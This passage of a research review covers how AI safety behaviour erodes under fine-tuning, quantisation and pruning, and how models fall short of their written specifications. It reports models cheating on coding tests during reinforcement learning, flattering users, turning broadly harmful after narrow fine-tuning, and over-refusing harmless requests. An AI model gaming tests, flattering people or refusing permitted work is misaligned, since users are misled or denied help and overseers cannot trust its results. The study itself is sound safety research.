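The distinction therefore survived, but its connection to behaviour weakened. This fits the argument that a goal can be a pointer to a concept the system already has, since the concept stayed and the pointer seems to have changed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a route from the model's internal states to refusal. It argues that this explains why refusals are both easy to lose and easy to restore.

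The distinction between harmful and harmless text may survive partly because it has other uses. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that models can already separate the two before any safety training, presumably because this helps them predict text. Some of the unrewarded functions in Ostrowski's experiment survived for a similar reason. But 200 steps is a short test, and much longer training might erode the distinction too.

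Part of the reason the probes worked almost perfectly is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, model versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request. A probe shows only that information is present, so the experiment does not prove that the change just before the answer causes the loss of refusals. Fine-tuning alters that position in general, since a probe for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation there.

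### Springing back towards pretraining

Before safety training, a language model is pretrained to predict huge amounts of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs them.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size that has to compress a large dataset and a small one saves the most bits by favouring the large one. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that when a little new data arrives, the model's fit to each old dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

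size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares pretraining and safety training to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force. If pretraining used a billion examples and safety training used 100,000, further training would worsen the model's fit to the safety examples about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining examples.

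This is a form of parsimony pressure, because the model uses its limited capacity for whatever saves the most bits. But the theorem describes a model trained on the old and new data together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data. The old data then doesn't directly influence training, so the theorem does not by itself show that fine-tuned models will revert to their earlier behavior.

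Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they trained models in three stages and saved a version after each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The result is consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and earlier versions may have given more predictable ones.

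In the second test, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first round began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the second round directly trained the opposite behaviour, so the scores could have fallen even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

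Training on unrelated data is a better test of whether models revert to earlier behaviour whenever training disturbs them. If they do, maths problems should weaken refusals about as much as general instructions do, but in Cao and colleagues' experiment they mostly did not. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity in a way that could fit this result. It proposes that models revert most when trained on examples whose target answers differ most from the safety-trained model's own answers.

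### Why varied examples make a rule last longer

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without a pull from the pretraining data. Each fine-tuning step raises the probability of the training answers and lowers the probability of what the model would otherwise have said. If the model would otherwise have refused, refusals lose probability. In the simplest version of their theory, where learning one token does not affect similar ones, the strength of this effect is:

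rebound = −p × A + (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability of a safe answer. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different safe options, so it is high when the model nearly always uses the same safe option. B is the same measure for unsafe options. If the rebound is negative, the model becomes less safe.

Suppose a model answers safely 90 per cent of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings, so B is 0.1. If every refusal starts the same way, A is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals are spread evenly over ten openings, A is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.08.

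Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. Models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, even when their starting scores were the same. A rarely needed exception may be especially easy to lose, because developers are likely to have few examples of it and little variety among them.

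The rebound also occurred in the other direction, with models trained to misbehave improving within a few steps of harmless training. But when Huang and colleagues returned models to about their original score and then repeated the first training, those that had trained longer the first time relearned faster. They point out that elasticity does not explain this difference between models with matching scores.

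These results resemble selection against a common behaviour more than drift or parsimony pressure. They agree with the theory's predictions, but Huang and colleagues could not measure the theory's two forces in large models. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and only with limited data.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Training a model to misbehave in one area can make it misbehave in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions, and the effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have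 this effect.

A model can fit such data with a general solution, such as "give harmful answers", or a narrow one, such as "give harmful answers only when writing code". In follow-up work, Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution on loss, parameter norm and stability under small parameter changes. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue in that work that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

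Weight decay penalises solutions with a lower norm less, and stability under small changes is related to degeneracy. A narrow solution needs a way to detect when it applies, which could increase its norm and make it more sensitive to noise in the parameters.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its system on cases where staff may release recalled anaesthetics without a doctor's signature. The general solution removes the signature requirement for every drug, while the narrow one removes it only for anaesthetics. If all the training cases involve anaesthetics, both solutions have the same loss. If the squared norm is 4 for the general solution and 9 for the narrow one, a weight decay setting of 0.01 gives penalties of 0.02 and 0.045, so training favours the general solution by 0.025.

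A few cases with other drugs would reverse the preference for the general solution. If that solution adds 2 to the loss on each such case, the narrow one is favoured once such cases make up more than 1.25 per cent of the data. The spread of a fault can therefore reflect both parsimony pressure and a lack of testing.

### How far a fault spreads

General and narrow solutions are two ends of a scale. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 prompts. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation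 was only −0.07.

The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. Li and colleagues also found no single internal direction for misalignment that all the models shared. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. This counts against the idea that every narrow fault activates the same general "evil" goal. A language model assigned the harmfulness scores, which correlated only moderately with a human's, at about 0.6.

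*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also found a regular pattern in models trained to give unsafe medical advice. The more often they gave it, the more often they gave unsafe do-it-yourself advice, and the relationship was almost a straight line when both frequencies were converted to a scale based on the bell curve. The line was steeper when training changed only the bottom three layers (slope 0.63) than when it changed only the top three (0.37), so the spread of unsafe advice depends partly on which layers change.

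Other results are less stable, because apparent changes in a model's goals can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

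### Keeping a rule in its context

An exception works only if a behaviour stays within certain conditions. OpenAI found that this can fail in ordinary training. Rewarding a chatbot for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led it to mention goblins in other conversations. To study this problem, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering users. They used 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of model, behaviour and prompt, 120 in all.

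A behaviour's narrowness is how often it appears under the training prompt, minus its average frequency under other prompts. A behaviour that appears 90 per cent of the time under its training prompt and an average of 30 per cent under other prompts has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

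Zhao and colleagues then changed that distance. Before teaching any of the behaviours, they trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. The narrowness of behaviours learned later under the playful prompt fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests. So a behaviour trained as an exception may spread beyond its context if that context closely resembles everyday use, and earlier, unrelated training can make this more likely.

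Penalising change directly can keep a behaviour in place. Zhao and colleagues penalised changes in the model's answers under a reference prompt, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In reinforcement learning on a task where models could cheat, this cut the rate of cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, while keeping the gains in accuracy. The penalty acts as a test for unwanted changes, so the earlier spread came at least partly from the lack of such tests.

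### Compressing a finished model

Developers often shrink a model before releasing it, to save memory and computing time. Quantisation rounds its parameters to fewer possible values, such as sixteen for 4-bit quantisation. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers. Both methods put pressure on size, as parsimony pressure does in genetic programming, but developers may apply them without any further selection for good behaviour.

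Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quality and refusals in 45 quantised versions of six models. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by about 11 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed roughly level or improved. Four of those cases, all at 4 bits, show how far the two measures can diverge. Quality here is a score for how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer:

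| Model | Quantisation method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found the same mismatch in medicine. When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest loss of any model on a test of medical knowledge (1.7 per cent) but the largest drop in refusal rate (17.8 per cent).

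In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) used small chat models to test whether refusals are so fragile that any disturbance of the same size would cause such losses. Quantising Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits made it more cautious. It fulfilled 34.8 per cent of a set of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0 per cent, and refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a different test, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B became more willing to produce harmful content.

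Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, or shuffled the real ones. Individual versions still shifted by up to several points, but the average shift was close to zero. Halving the real errors gave a smaller shift in the original direction, and reversing their signs reversed the estimated shift. The changes therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding errors, not from noise in general. Another 4-bit format had no significant effect on either model.

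Quantisation thus resembles a single large mutation more than gradual drift, and its effect can go in either direction. Developers can miss the damage because they often test only general ability, not refusals. Most of this evidence comes from small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

Pruning tends to do more harm than quantization. *UniComp* (2026) tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on moral judgement and awareness of other people's perspectives and emotions. Two versions quantized to 4 bits kept 99 and 100 per cent of the original's overall ethics score, while versions with half the parameters removed kept between 72 and 96 per cent, depending on the method. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing layers from small models made every model family refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusal rates were 66 to 97 per cent before the layers were removed and 29 to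 51 per cent afterwards.

The second study also shows that later training strongly affects what a model refuses. An unpruned Qwen model refused 97 per cent of harmful requests, but also 51 per cent of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. A method that left out safety examples produced a model that refused only 6 per cent of harmless requests, but only 50 per cent of harmful ones.

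Individual decisions can also change while averages stay stable. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantised models in which up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores moved by less than 2 per cent. Answers that had been uncertain before quantisation were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation generally did not widen the gaps between social groups, which is compatible with many individual answers changing in both directions. Exceptions could be especially vulnerable to such changes, because they often depend on close decisions.

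### Keeping to a long specification

Refusing harmful requests is a single broad rule. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents with many rules for how the companies' models should behave, so they are closer to an intricate goal specification.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well models followed their own developers' documents, using a model from the same developer to judge compliance. Compliance rates differed between developers by nearly 20 per cent. *BMMS* (2026) focused on rules the documents mark as hard constraints. When tested on its own developer's document, GPT-4o broke 70.7 per cent of these rules at least once. Claude Sonnet broke 9.1 per cent and Claude Haiku broke none.

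The documents account for part of this gap, since all three models broke the Model Spec's hard constraints more often than the constitution's. GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec tested. The newer GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 31.7 per cent on the Model Spec's hard constraints, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. But two Claude models had rates of 22.0 and 23.2 per cent, even though their developer did not help write the Model Spec. A model's general training can therefore affect compliance more than whether its own developer wrote the rules.

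These studies compare finished models, so they do not show whether extended reinforcement learning preserves or weakens a model's adherence to its specification. A violation could mean that the model never learned the rule, that later training weakened it, or that the model put another rule first. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly during reinforcement learning, checking each clause separately. Each clause would need many tests, because the model may break some rules only occasionally.
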